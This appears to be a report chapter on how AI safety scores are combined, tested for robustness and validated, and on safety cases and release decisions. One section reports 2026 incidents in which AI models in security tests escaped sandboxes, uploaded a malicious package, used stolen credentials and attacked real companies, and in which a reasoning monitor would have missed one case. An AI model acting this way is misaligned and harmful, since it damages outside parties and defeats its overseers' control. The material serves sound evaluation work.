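A one-point lead is also small compared with how much such scores move over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a table from July 2025, Anthropic led OpenAI on that dimension by 28% to 27%. In SaferAI's study five months later, it trailed by 26% to 32%. In the Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the same set of tables, Anthropic scored 26% and OpenAI 34%, and both scored at least five points lower in SaferAI's study. The companies' documents may have changed, or the scoring may have become stricter.

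Anthropic's lead in the AI Safety Index depends much less on the weights. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best score in every domain, so no reweighting could have changed first place. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI now leads in risk assessment. Both companies have a C+ there, so the gap is at most about 0.4 grade points. OpenAI would come first overall only if that domain had more than half of the total weight.

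### Why a stable ranking can hide an unstable verdict

Makers of indices often test robustness by calculating the rank correlation between two versions of an index, which is 1 if both put everything in the same order. This is a poor test when the verdict depends on a pass mark, because lowering every score equally leaves the correlation at 1 but can turn passes into fails.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes a dashboard that organises test results by the risks named in the EU Code of Practice. It covers 18 models, tested with reworded questions and simulated workplace scenarios. The dashboard's average and worst-case settings rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99 calculated from the published scores, but the worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower. With a pass mark of 70, 13 of the 18 models would pass on the average and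 only 2 on the worst case.

Moving the dashboard's slider for w, the weight of a model's capability in the combined score, can also reverse a verdict. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 reaches the pass mark of 70 only if w is below 0.31. A less safe and less capable model, with a safety score of 40 and a capability score of 10, passes only if w is above 0.69. The slider makes the assumption visible to users, but someone still has to choose a value for w before the score can support a decision. In a survey of 21 users, 20 found the score's meaning clear, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

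Tiers, like pass marks, can change with the weights even when the ranking stays similar. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) rates how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility that AI systems could have feelings, and sorts them into five tiers. Under equal weights, the rank correlation with the original version was 0.995 and one jurisdiction changed tier. Under an extreme set of weights, the rank correlation was still 0.957, but 10 of the 31 changed tier.

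Rost also had language models score the same jurisdictions several times. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3, on both sides of the tier boundary at 40. Rost considers tiers the right level of precision for such noisy scores. This is reasonable for jurisdictions in the middle of a tier, but it doesn't help those near a boundary. Rost reports that the United States kept its tier in every run, yet gives its lowest score as 38.5, which belongs in the tier below.

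### Which alternatives count as defensible

The result of any robustness test depends on which alternatives its designers include. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how well they govern AI. It gives government policy a weight of 0.6, enabling conditions such as the rule of law 0.3, and civil society engagement 0.1. The researchers calculated the ranking in 47 ways. They produced 42 versions by combining seven normalisation methods, three sets of weights and two combination rules, and the other five by using methods based only on ranks.

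Ranks varied least at the top and bottom and most in the middle. Norway came first in every version used for the published ranges, and South Sudan came last. But South Africa, ranked 77th, ranged from 48th to 79th, and China, ranked 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd. Even among the versions closest to the official method, about 35% of countries moved by more than ten places.

The geometric mean changed the ranking more than any other choice, especially when combined with equal weights. This happened even though Adeleke and colleagues softened its effect by adding 50 points to each country's three component scores and subtracting 50 from the result. They left all the geometric versions out of the published ranges, which cover only 15 versions based on the arithmetic mean and omit each country's best and worst rank. They explain that many countries have zeros in the survey data, which sharply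 lower a geometric mean, and that letting strengths offset weaknesses suits a field as young as AI governance.

These are legitimate reasons to prefer the arithmetic mean, and Adeleke and colleagues openly state what they left out. But a reader who sees only the ranges will think the ranks are more certain than the full test showed. The test also didn't vary the penalty for documented government use of AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. This penalty lowers the scores of 35 countries by between 4% and 10%, and the 47 versions don't show what would happen if it were larger.

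When judging a release, the assessors should exclude a method only for a reason they would have accepted before seeing its result. For example, if they exclude the weakest-link rule because the controls back each other up, they should be able to show that the controls do so on every pathway.

### Uncertainty from the test sample

A score based on a limited number of test cases is uncertain even when everyone agrees on the method. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the test cases, with replacement, and recalculating all the scores on it. This gives an interval for the combined score. A system passes if the whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "undecided".

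One of their examples simulates two checks on an AI agent. The first decides whether the agent may take an action, and the second verifies afterwards that the action matched what was authorised. The combined score is 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The verdict is a pass at a threshold of 0.75 but undecided at 0.80, even though the score is above both.

The errors in the two scores are correlated because both checks use related evidence. Ignoring this correlation narrows the interval by 11%, to between 0.773 and 0.843, so the system wrongly passes at a threshold of 0.77. In another example, with two models tested on the same data, the interval was 24% too narrow. Ignoring the correlation can also make an interval too wide if the errors tend to cancel out. In simulations with known true scores, intervals calculated without the correlation contained the true score between 80%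 and nearly 100% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

The effect could be large in the invented release, for instance if the same team scored every control and tended to be generous. If the errors in the eight scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the arithmetic mean rises from 3.0 to 4.5, and the chance of a fail rises from about 2% to about 8%. This correlation is between errors in measuring the controls, which is a separate problem from controls missing the same harmful cases.

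Sokolov and colleagues warn that the usual methods of calculating an interval for the minimum become unreliable when two scores are nearly tied for lowest. In that situation, two standard methods gave widths that differed by about a quarter. The researchers recommend looking at the intervals of the separate scores instead.

An interval of this kind reflects only sampling error in the test data. For one credit-scoring model, the combined score was 0.63 with an arithmetic mean and 0.54 with a geometric mean, and the two 95% intervals did not overlap. The choice of mean therefore mattered more than sampling error, so a narrow interval around one score doesn't show that another way of combining the results would give a similar score.

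### A four-check protocol

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues propose four checks for anyone who builds a composite indicator:

1. State how far the combination rule lets good scores offset bad ones, and say where in the calculation each of the index's requirements is met.
2. Recalculate the ranking with a generalised mean at a range of exponents, from the arithmetic mean to the minimum, using the same weights. Report which exponent comes closest to the chosen method, the rank correlations with a baseline, how many ranks change and by how much.
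3. Compare a balanced set of scores with a very uneven one that has the same arithmetic mean, and report what share of its score the uneven set keeps.
4. Report the range of each country's rank across all defensible methods, weights, scales and thresholds.

The third check compares a release with a balanced one that has the same arithmetic mean, so it works even for a single release. For the invented release, the balanced one would score 76.25 on all eight controls. The invented release's overall score is 100% of the balanced release's under the arithmetic mean, 92% under the geometric mean, 79% under the harmonic mean and 26% under the minimum. These percentages depend on where the scale starts, so the assessors should state the scale. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues give an example in which the same method produces 62% on one scale and 90% on another.

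The second and fourth checks need some adjustment because a single release has no rank. Instead of a rank, the assessors can record the verdict in each version and the flip points.

If the checks show narrow ranges and high correlations, da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend the simplest transparent method. If the ranges are wide, they recommend publishing them with the headline number, explaining the choice of rule and keeping the separate scores visible. For a release, the simplest transparent method should be used only if both the rankings and the verdicts agree.

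They would also publish every threshold, along with what the result would be without it. In the invented release, the company would have to disclose that the average passes at 76.25 and that only the separate requirement on model-weight security stops the release. Anyone who later proposed dropping that requirement would have to argue openly that protection against theft doesn't matter.

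## Checking whether scores predict safety failures

A verdict can pass every check in the previous section and still be wrong, because the scores may measure the wrong thing. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores recorded at one time predict later outcomes. A safety score has it if systems with higher scores later have fewer or milder failures under similar conditions.

A fair test has five steps:

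1. Record the scores and the method before anyone knows the outcomes.
2. Define the outcome, including what counts as one failure and how to grade its severity.
3. Allow for exposure, since a system that faces more attempts has more chances to fail.
4. Allow for differences in how thoroughly people look for failures and report them.
5. Compare the score with a simple baseline, such as company size. A detailed score that predicts no better than one public number adds little.

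The third and fourth steps matter because outsiders see only some of the failures:

disclosed failures = a × q × d

As before, a is the number of attempts and q is the share that succeed. The new term, d, is the share of successful attempts that the company finds and makes public. Suppose company A's controls let through half the share of attempts that company B's do. If A faces three times as many attempts and makes public twice the share of successful ones, it will report three times as many successful attempts as B, even though its controls are better.

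### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The first edition, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. COVID-19 began to spread at about the same time, so the scores were on record before anyone knew how countries would fare in the pandemic.

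Early results were poor. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between a country's score and its COVID-19 deaths per million people, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. In a model of deaths up to 1 July 2020 that included other factors, the score had no significant effect. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

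The score was also poor at predicting how soon countries detected their first case. Countries with more air travel from affected Chinese cities found cases earlier. This travel alone explained about 63% of the variation in timing after Haider and colleagues excluded Nepal, an outlier.

The study also covered the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment used by the World Health Organization (WHO). Its scores correlated with the Index at 0.82, but they did not predict deaths either. Makers of composite indicators often compare their results with similar indicators, but this case shows that two indicators can agree closely even when neither predicts the outcome.

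Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, listed six early analyses in which higher scores went with worse outcomes, and argued that they were done too early. Across 20 European countries, the correlation between scores and COVID-19 deaths per person was +0.52 in July 2020, had disappeared by the end of that year, and reached −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021. The first studies came out before several countries had faced a serious outbreak, including Bulgaria and Hungary, which had few deaths in the first wave but some of the highest death rates a year later.

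However, the baseline, income per person, did just as well. In July 2021, the Index had a correlation of −0.69 with excess mortality (deaths above the number expected in normal times), compared with −0.71 for income per person.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made the most careful attempt to allow for age and under-reporting. They studied 183 countries and calculated a ratio for each:

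ratio = excess deaths / Σ u_i p_i

Here u_i is the COVID-19 death rate in age group i in the United States, and p_i is the number of people of that age in the country being assessed. The ratio compares a country's excess deaths with the number it would have had at American death rates. Before this adjustment, the Index's correlation with excess deaths per person was +0.11. Afterwards, it was −0.39, in the expected direction. The main analysis used the Index's 2021 edition, which appeared during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

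The finding still depended on whose estimates of excess deaths the researchers used. The table shows how much the ratio changed with each five-point increase in the Index, after adjusting for national income.

| Source of the estimates | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation | −0.21 |
| WHO | +0.07 |
| *The Economist* | +0.01 |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ledesma and colleagues prefer the first source because the others rely more on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. This is reasonable, but the main result then depends on one set of estimates. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* notes that the team included people from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so one of the Index's makers helped test it. The team also published the unfavourable results.

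Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but mostly because advanced economies had both higher scores and fewer excess deaths. Advanced economies scored 57.9 on average, and emerging economies 47.4. Within each group, the relation between score and excess mortality was not statistically significant in most years, though splitting the sample made a modest effect harder to detect.

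Results within the United States were also mixed. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) tested two other preparedness indices on the 50 states and the District of Columbia. In the first part of 2020, states with higher scores reported more COVID-19 deaths. In the next period, higher scores on one index were associated with lower excess mortality. The study found no other significant associations.

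The GHS Index probably reflects something useful, but much of that may be general wealth and competent government. Its "risk environment" category, which includes political stability, infrastructure and government effectiveness, had the most consistent link to lower mortality. A rating of AI companies could similarly measure which companies are large and well organised. Goldschmidt adds that a preparedness score can predict results only if it also accounts for how governments will use their capabilities. Likewise, if an AI developer's managers can overrule its safety team, a score for that developer has to account for what the managers will do.

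### Security ratings and later breaches

Cybersecurity offers a better test because there are thousands of companies to compare and breaches are common. Firms such as Bitsight rate a company's security from outside by looking for signs like badly configured servers. A 2022 study by Bitsight and the insurance broker Marsh McLennan found a statistically significant correlation between Bitsight's ratings and cyber incidents. Bitsight sells the ratings, so it has an interest in the result.

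The 2015 academic study *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* used 258 externally visible features to predict more than 1,000 reported incidents. Its model flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. US government agencies supported the research, but one of the researchers co-founded a company that sold such predictions.

Even with results this good, the model would raise many false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 companies were going to have a breach next year, the model would flag 180 of them and 980 of the other 9,800, so only about 16% of the flagged companies would have a breach. Such a rating can help an insurer set prices across many customers, but it is weak evidence about any one company.

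### AI companies' grades and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that they breached Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic then searched its own records and described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

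In all four of Anthropic's cases, the model's exercise was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

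According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a configuration error also caused Meta's case, while OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Willison (2026) relays a report that Google had confirmed three break-ins by its Gemini model in May. The table lists these cases beside the scores in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index.

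| Company | Index score | Known cases of models entering outside systems during security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | At least 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1 |
| The other five | 0.33 to 0.88 | None in these reports |

The four companies with known cases also have the four highest scores. If OpenAI is counted as having one case and the last five companies as having none, the rank correlation between scores and cases is 0.88. Taken at face value, this suggests that higher scores predict more break-ins, much as the first GHS Index studies seemed to show that greater preparedness predicted more deaths.

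This is not a fair test of the index, partly because nine companies are too few and the cases are not independent. Willison's source links the testing company Irregular to incidents at all four developers, and Anthropic traces its four cases to exercises built by a single partner. One contractor's mistakes may therefore explain much of the pattern, just as a common cause can explain why several controls fail together.

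Disclosure also differed between companies, and a company that never looked for cases would have none to report. Anthropic found its first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed the fourth. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Exposure differed too, because a company that runs more hacking tests with more capable models gives those models more opportunities to break into something.

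Safety failures are hard to define. The OECD's incident monitor, which publishes AI-generated summaries, has two entries that apparently describe the same event at Meta. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports changes to another company's systems and classifies them as harm. Counts also depend on whether the unit is an incident or a run, since Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. Neither figure includes a case in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

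The scores also cannot count as predictions of Google's cases in May or Anthropic's fourth case in January. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, after those cases had happened, although the public learned of them later. Because safety incidents are one of the index's indicators, future grades will partly include the outcome they are supposed to predict. If reviewers simply mark down companies with more known incidents, they will penalise those that search hardest for them.

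Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as in these incidents. Its tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. No change to the weights or the combination rule could have revealed this gap in the list of tests.

Anthropic has since built such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This is encouraging, but the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the original incidents. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in its released products would have stopped the three main cases. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the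 Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the reasoning that nothing was real. These checks help find weak controls, but only new incidents or unseen tests can show whether the repaired controls work more generally.

### The best company and a safe company

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself has warned could escape human control. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

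The signatories include the chair and the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, which ranks Anthropic first in its index. David Krueger, one of the seven experts on the index's review panel, also signed. The ranking and the statement are consistent because the ranking compares Anthropic with eight other companies, while the statement applies an absolute standard to it.

However, the statement does not define its standard, and its signatories may not share one. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as a mix of safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The statement is also about a company's strategy, so it cannot show whether a particular model is ready for release.

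### When a score becomes a target

A score that predicts safety failures well today may stop doing so once companies work to raise it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Before anyone cares about the score, careful companies tend to do well on both what it measures and what it leaves out. Once it affects sales or regulation, companies have a reason to improve only what it measures. The score then rises without the rest of their safety work improving, so its past accuracy becomes a poor guide to how well it predicts now.

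Governments began to treat their rank in the World Bank's *Doing Business* index as a goal. The index compared up to 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to do things like start a company or get a construction permit. In 2012, Russia's president ordered the government to raise the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Some reforms made life easier for businesses, but a government could also concentrate on the few procedures the index covered.

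The people who produced the scores came under pressure too. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and found that World Bank staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition after pressure from the bank's leadership. The changes raised China from 85th place to 78th. The bank's chief executive at the time rejected the findings about her role. The bank discontinued the index in September 2021. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, also surveys companies about how the rules work in practice.

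AI ratings can be distorted in two ways. A company can write a fuller safety framework without following it, and an assessor whose employer wants to launch a product may feel pressure to raise a score. Keeping some tests secret helps with the first problem but not the second. To address the second, assessors need protection from the people responsible for the launch. They should also keep the original scores and record who changed them and why.

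### The case for scoring anyway

Supporters of indices can reply that indices also serve to make information visible. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which asks about matters such as whistleblowing that public documents often do not cover. The separate findings are useful even if the total score predicts nothing. For example, the Institute recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and anyone can judge that proposal without relying on the total score.

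Publicity may also push companies to improve, though the evidence is thin. Among the eight companies graded in both the winter and summer editions, one grade rose (Meta's), four fell and three stayed the same. The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the index, and changes to its panel and indicators make the grades harder to compare.

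A low score can also prevent the failure it predicts. If a company reads that its model weights are poorly secured and fixes the problem, the predicted theft may never happen, and the score will look like a false alarm. This is a good reason to record what companies did after each assessment. But if every failed prediction were excused this way, no evidence could count against a score.

An index's developers can also use its failures to find out what to add. The GHS Index team used the pandemic to check whether the 2019 edition had contained the right information and to look for missing factors.

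### Testing the invented release's scores

A company with one release can't calculate a correlation, but it can compare the predicted miss rates with those it observes after deployment. The assessors of the invented release predicted that 0.2% of misuse attempts would succeed if the controls were independent, and 1% if refusals and the classifier shared as many misses as in the later example. If the company fixes its theft problem, releases the agent and reviews 1,000 misuse attempts, it should find about 2 successes under the first prediction and 10 under the second. Six or more successes would occur less than 2% of the time if the true rate were 0.2%, but about 93% of the time if it were 1%.

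The reviewers must look for these attempts in a random sample of all traffic. If they look only at cases that account monitoring flagged, they will miss the attempts that got past it.

A company can't validate protection against theft this way, because real attempts are rare and a single success could be disastrous. For such risks, it has to rely on realistic staged attacks by people who did not design the controls. Evidence from deployment is also incomplete, because the company releases only the systems that pass. It doesn't see how the rejected systems would have behaved after release, so it can't easily tell whether the pass mark was too strict. Trials in a closed environment can provide some of the missing evidence.

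### Signs that a score is misleading

Some warning signs appear before anyone has enough failures for a statistical test:

- Scores improve on familiar tests but not on new ones.
- Many releases score just above the pass mark and very few just below it.
- The total rises after a change to the scale, the weights or the list of controls, although the system is the same.
- Failures keep happening in ways that no item on the list covers.
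- Reported incidents fall after the company cuts back on looking for them.
- A simple fact, such as the size of the company or the age of the model, predicts failures as well as the score does.
- High-scoring and low-scoring systems fail equally often after allowing for how much people use them and how hard the company looks for failures.

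## Making and recording the release decision

Whoever decides on a release should first settle the questions that can block it. The following order does this with the results of the earlier steps:

1. Check the hard requirements.
2. Compare each threat pathway with its risk tolerance. Use measured joint miss rates where they exist and cautious assumptions where they don't.
3. Test whether the result survives other reasonable choices.
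4. State how confident the assessors are in the evidence and what could prove them wrong.
5. Decide whether to release, release with conditions, or hold the release back.

A good result at one step can't make up for a failure at another. The assessors should still finish the first four steps after a failure, so that the company gets the whole list of repairs at once. None of the steps needs a total score, although the company can keep one to track its progress between releases.

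### The verdict on the invented release

The hypothetical release is not ready because two of its three pathways exceed the company's limits, and the third is too close to the limit to tell whether it exceeds it. This holds even though the release's average of 76.25 is above the pass mark of 70.

| | Theft | Misuse | Damaging actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard requirement | Model-weight security needs 95 and scores 20 | None | None |
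| Attempts that succeed | 80% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Limit | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| What would change the result | A miss rate one-sixteenth as high | Refusals and the classifier jointly missing 2.5% instead of 5% | The rollback procedure missing more than 25% instead of 20% |
| Result | Fails | Fails | Undecided |

The theft result would still be a fail even if the tests had exaggerated the problem, since a success rate of only 40% would be eight times the limit. The misuse result would be a pass, at 0.2%, if its three controls failed independently, but it becomes a fail once the assessors allow for cases that both refusals and the classifier miss.

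The 0.4% estimate for damaging actions looks acceptable, but it relies on a test of only 100 staged actions. Operators reversed 80 of them, so the true share they fail to reverse could plausibly be from about 13% to 29%. At 29%, the pathway would exceed its limit.

The company could change the verdict by improving its controls against theft and misuse. To bring theft within the limit, it could raise model-weight security to 95 or add a second control that stops at least 15 of every 16 thefts that get past the current one. For misuse, raising account monitoring from 80 to 90 would halve the success rate to 0.5%, which is exactly the limit. Replacing the classifier with one that catches more of the misuse that the refusals miss would leave a larger margin below the limit.

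For damaging actions, showing directly that a success rate of 0.4% is below the 0.5% limit would take roughly 19,000 staged attempts. If the company instead improved the AI action reviewer from 90 to 95, the estimated rate would fall to 0.2%, and a much smaller test could confirm that it was within the limit.

Restricting the release to a few trusted customers would not solve the theft problem. Thieves can steal the weights of a model that the company never releases, so the company should start fixing that problem whatever it decides about the launch.

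### Safety cases

Some evidence behind such a verdict, like the reasons for thinking that staged thefts resemble real ones, can't be expressed as a score. A safety case is a good place for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the British defence ministry's definition, which requires a safety case's argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces safety cases to a British committee on workplace safety in the 1970s. The committee observed that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Under safety cases, operators instead had to assess their own risks and justify their own controls. This history is relevant to AI because the systems change faster than the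 rules.

A safety case has a main claim, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, and evidence for each of those. It should also contain the counter-evidence, which specialists call defeaters. For misuse of the invented release, it would look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No more than 0.5% of misuse attempts succeed |
| Argument | An attempt succeeds only if all three controls miss it, the test cases resemble real attempts, and no account bypasses the controls |
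| Evidence | Results for every test case on all three controls, a comparison of the test cases with known attacks, and a list of exempt accounts |
| Counter-evidence | Refusals and the classifier jointly miss 5% of the test cases, so about 1% of attempts succeed |

The counter-evidence defeats the claim, however good the comparison of test cases or the list of accounts is. The company has to repair the controls or make a weaker claim, and a weaker claim would not meet its risk tolerance.

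A developer can argue that a model isn't capable of causing a harm (an inability case) or that safeguards prevent the harm even though the model is capable of it (a control case). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through a control case. Its main claim is that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm above a set threshold. The case also allows for the time a developer needs to notice a growing risk and change the deployment, which it arbitrarily sets at one month. A developer that needs a month to respond must therefore show that the risk will stay below the threshold for at least the next month.

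Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind. Its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. It also lists limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This format lets a critic dispute one claim and see which conclusions depend on it.

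The people who build a safety case want it to succeed, so others have to look for counter-evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends three rounds of criticism, by the team itself, by experts elsewhere in the company, and by outsiders. It compares this to a trial, where the opposing biases of two lawyers partly cancel out. It also cites outside reviewers of a missile defence system who discovered a risk of accidental launch. One of them credited the discovery partly to having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

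### The dispute over numerical confidence

A claim about risk is different from the level of confidence in that claim. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecaster, who may predict a sunny day and also know that such predictions are right 19 times out of 20. It is unclear whether anyone can calculate a similar figure for a safety case.

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for quantifying how well evidence supports a safety argument and found counterexamples to nine. One technique assessed an argument that a system was safe because its developers had dealt with 21 hazards. With good evidence on every hazard, support for the claim that the system was safe was 0.80 out of 1. When the evidence on one hazard became very bad, support fell only to 0.77. They then relabelled 19 of the well-handled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or its dangers,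 and support dropped to 0.08.

With another technique, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86% when the researchers lowered the confidence that developers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%. The researchers concluded that nobody should base decisions about critical systems on such techniques without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy.

Barrett and colleagues had the opposite difficulty: their calculations gave very low confidence. They examined one part of a case about cyberattacks, the claim that a company could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This claim depends on seven smaller judgments that all have to be right. Multiplying illustrative confidences of between 0.6 and 0.9 in each judgment gives 0.17. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, meaning one minus each confidence. The total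 is 1.5, which exceeds 1 and so leaves no confidence in the claim.

To reach 95% for this one claim, a company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven judgments, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and a complete safety case would contain many more judgments. Under both methods, every additional claim that carries any doubt also lowers the total, so a more thorough safety case scores worse.

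The two methods come from earlier work by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either for general use. Their new method uses different formulas depending on how the smaller claims support the larger one. For example, two very different tests of the same property can give more confidence together than either gives alone.

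Bloomfield and Rushby also reply to Graydon and Holloway by having assessors calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic and dealt with the counter-evidence. The one badly handled hazard among 21 would therefore stop the assessment before any confidence was calculated. This is a good answer to the problem of hidden failures, but it means the most important judgments come before the numbers. The numbers also still start from people's opinions. Bloomfield and Rushby defend the method by reasoning about examples, which doesn't meet the demand for direct evidence that it is accurate.

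Avoiding numbers also has drawbacks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they also mention the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low while engineers had serious concerns about the seals.

The most practical use of numerical confidence is to see how much depends on the argument being right. Bloomfield and Rushby give this formula:

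R = P × R_ok + (1 − P) × R_not

P is the confidence that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_not is the risk without it. Suppose the company in the invented example improves its model-weight security, and tests suggest that only 3% of theft attempts would now succeed. If the assessors are 90% confident in those tests, and would otherwise assume the old success rate of 80%, the estimate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 80% = 10.7%, more than twice the 5% limit. They would need 97.4% confidence to meet the limit.

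Even a test result of 0% would leave the estimate at 8% with the same confidence. The company would therefore gain more from a second, independent test than from a better result on the first. This comparison matters more than the exact figures, and it holds for a wide range of plausible opinions.

### A single number, a dashboard or a verdict with reasons

The company must also choose how to present the result. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues say that a single index helps people track progress, compare cases, communicate briefly and find bottlenecks. These advantages are useful in an annual report on many releases.

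A dashboard shows several measures side by side without combining them. The United Nations' expert group on measures beyond gross domestic product chose a dashboard in its 2026 report and proposed no composite index. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues say it did so because such different things are hard to combine without arbitrary weights or unrealistic trade-offs. The group also proposed a scientific committee to develop headline indicators, so it saw a need for something shorter than a full dashboard.

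A dashboard leaves each reader to weigh the scores, so two managers could reach opposite release decisions from the same scores without explaining why. Dashboards make sense for countries, whose citizens disagree about priorities and don't have to reach one yes-or-no answer.

A verdict with reasons is the best format for a release decision. It should give the answer first, then each pathway's result beside its limit, the reasons, and the evidence that could change them. A dashboard of control scores can follow, with the average last if the company still wants it.

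To present confidence to executives with little technical background, Barrett and colleagues suggest a diagram that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among reviewers and the numerical confidence. They also recommend stating the chance of harm instead of the chance of safety, because people accept the same risk more readily when it is described as a 90% chance that things will go well.

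The evaluator can add a signed statement confirming that they understand the system, have actively explored doubts and have identified what evidence would disprove the claim. Barrett and colleagues take this idea from Bloomfield and Rushby. The signature makes a particular person responsible for having taken these steps, though it doesn't guarantee that the judgment is correct.

The method behind the verdict depends on the situation:

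| Situation | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Ranking many systems | A weighted average or geometric mean, published with the range of ranks under other reasonable choices |
| Necessary controls, which must all work | A hard requirement on each, or the product of their success rates if these are known and independent |
| Redundant controls, any of which can stop the harm | The joint miss rate, measured on the same cases |
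| Separate threat pathways | A separate limit for each pathway, all of which the release must meet |
| Poor evidence | A range of credible values, with no approval if the verdict changes within the range |

### Who decides and who can overrule

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI and found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

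OpenAI's framework is clearer about who has authority, since it lets the company's leadership override the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute wants that power removed.

There is a reasonable case for letting a company's leaders overrule their advisers. Advisers can be wrong, and leaders are accountable for matters outside the advisers' expertise. But leaders are also under the most pressure to launch, and advisers give little protection if leaders can overrule them silently.

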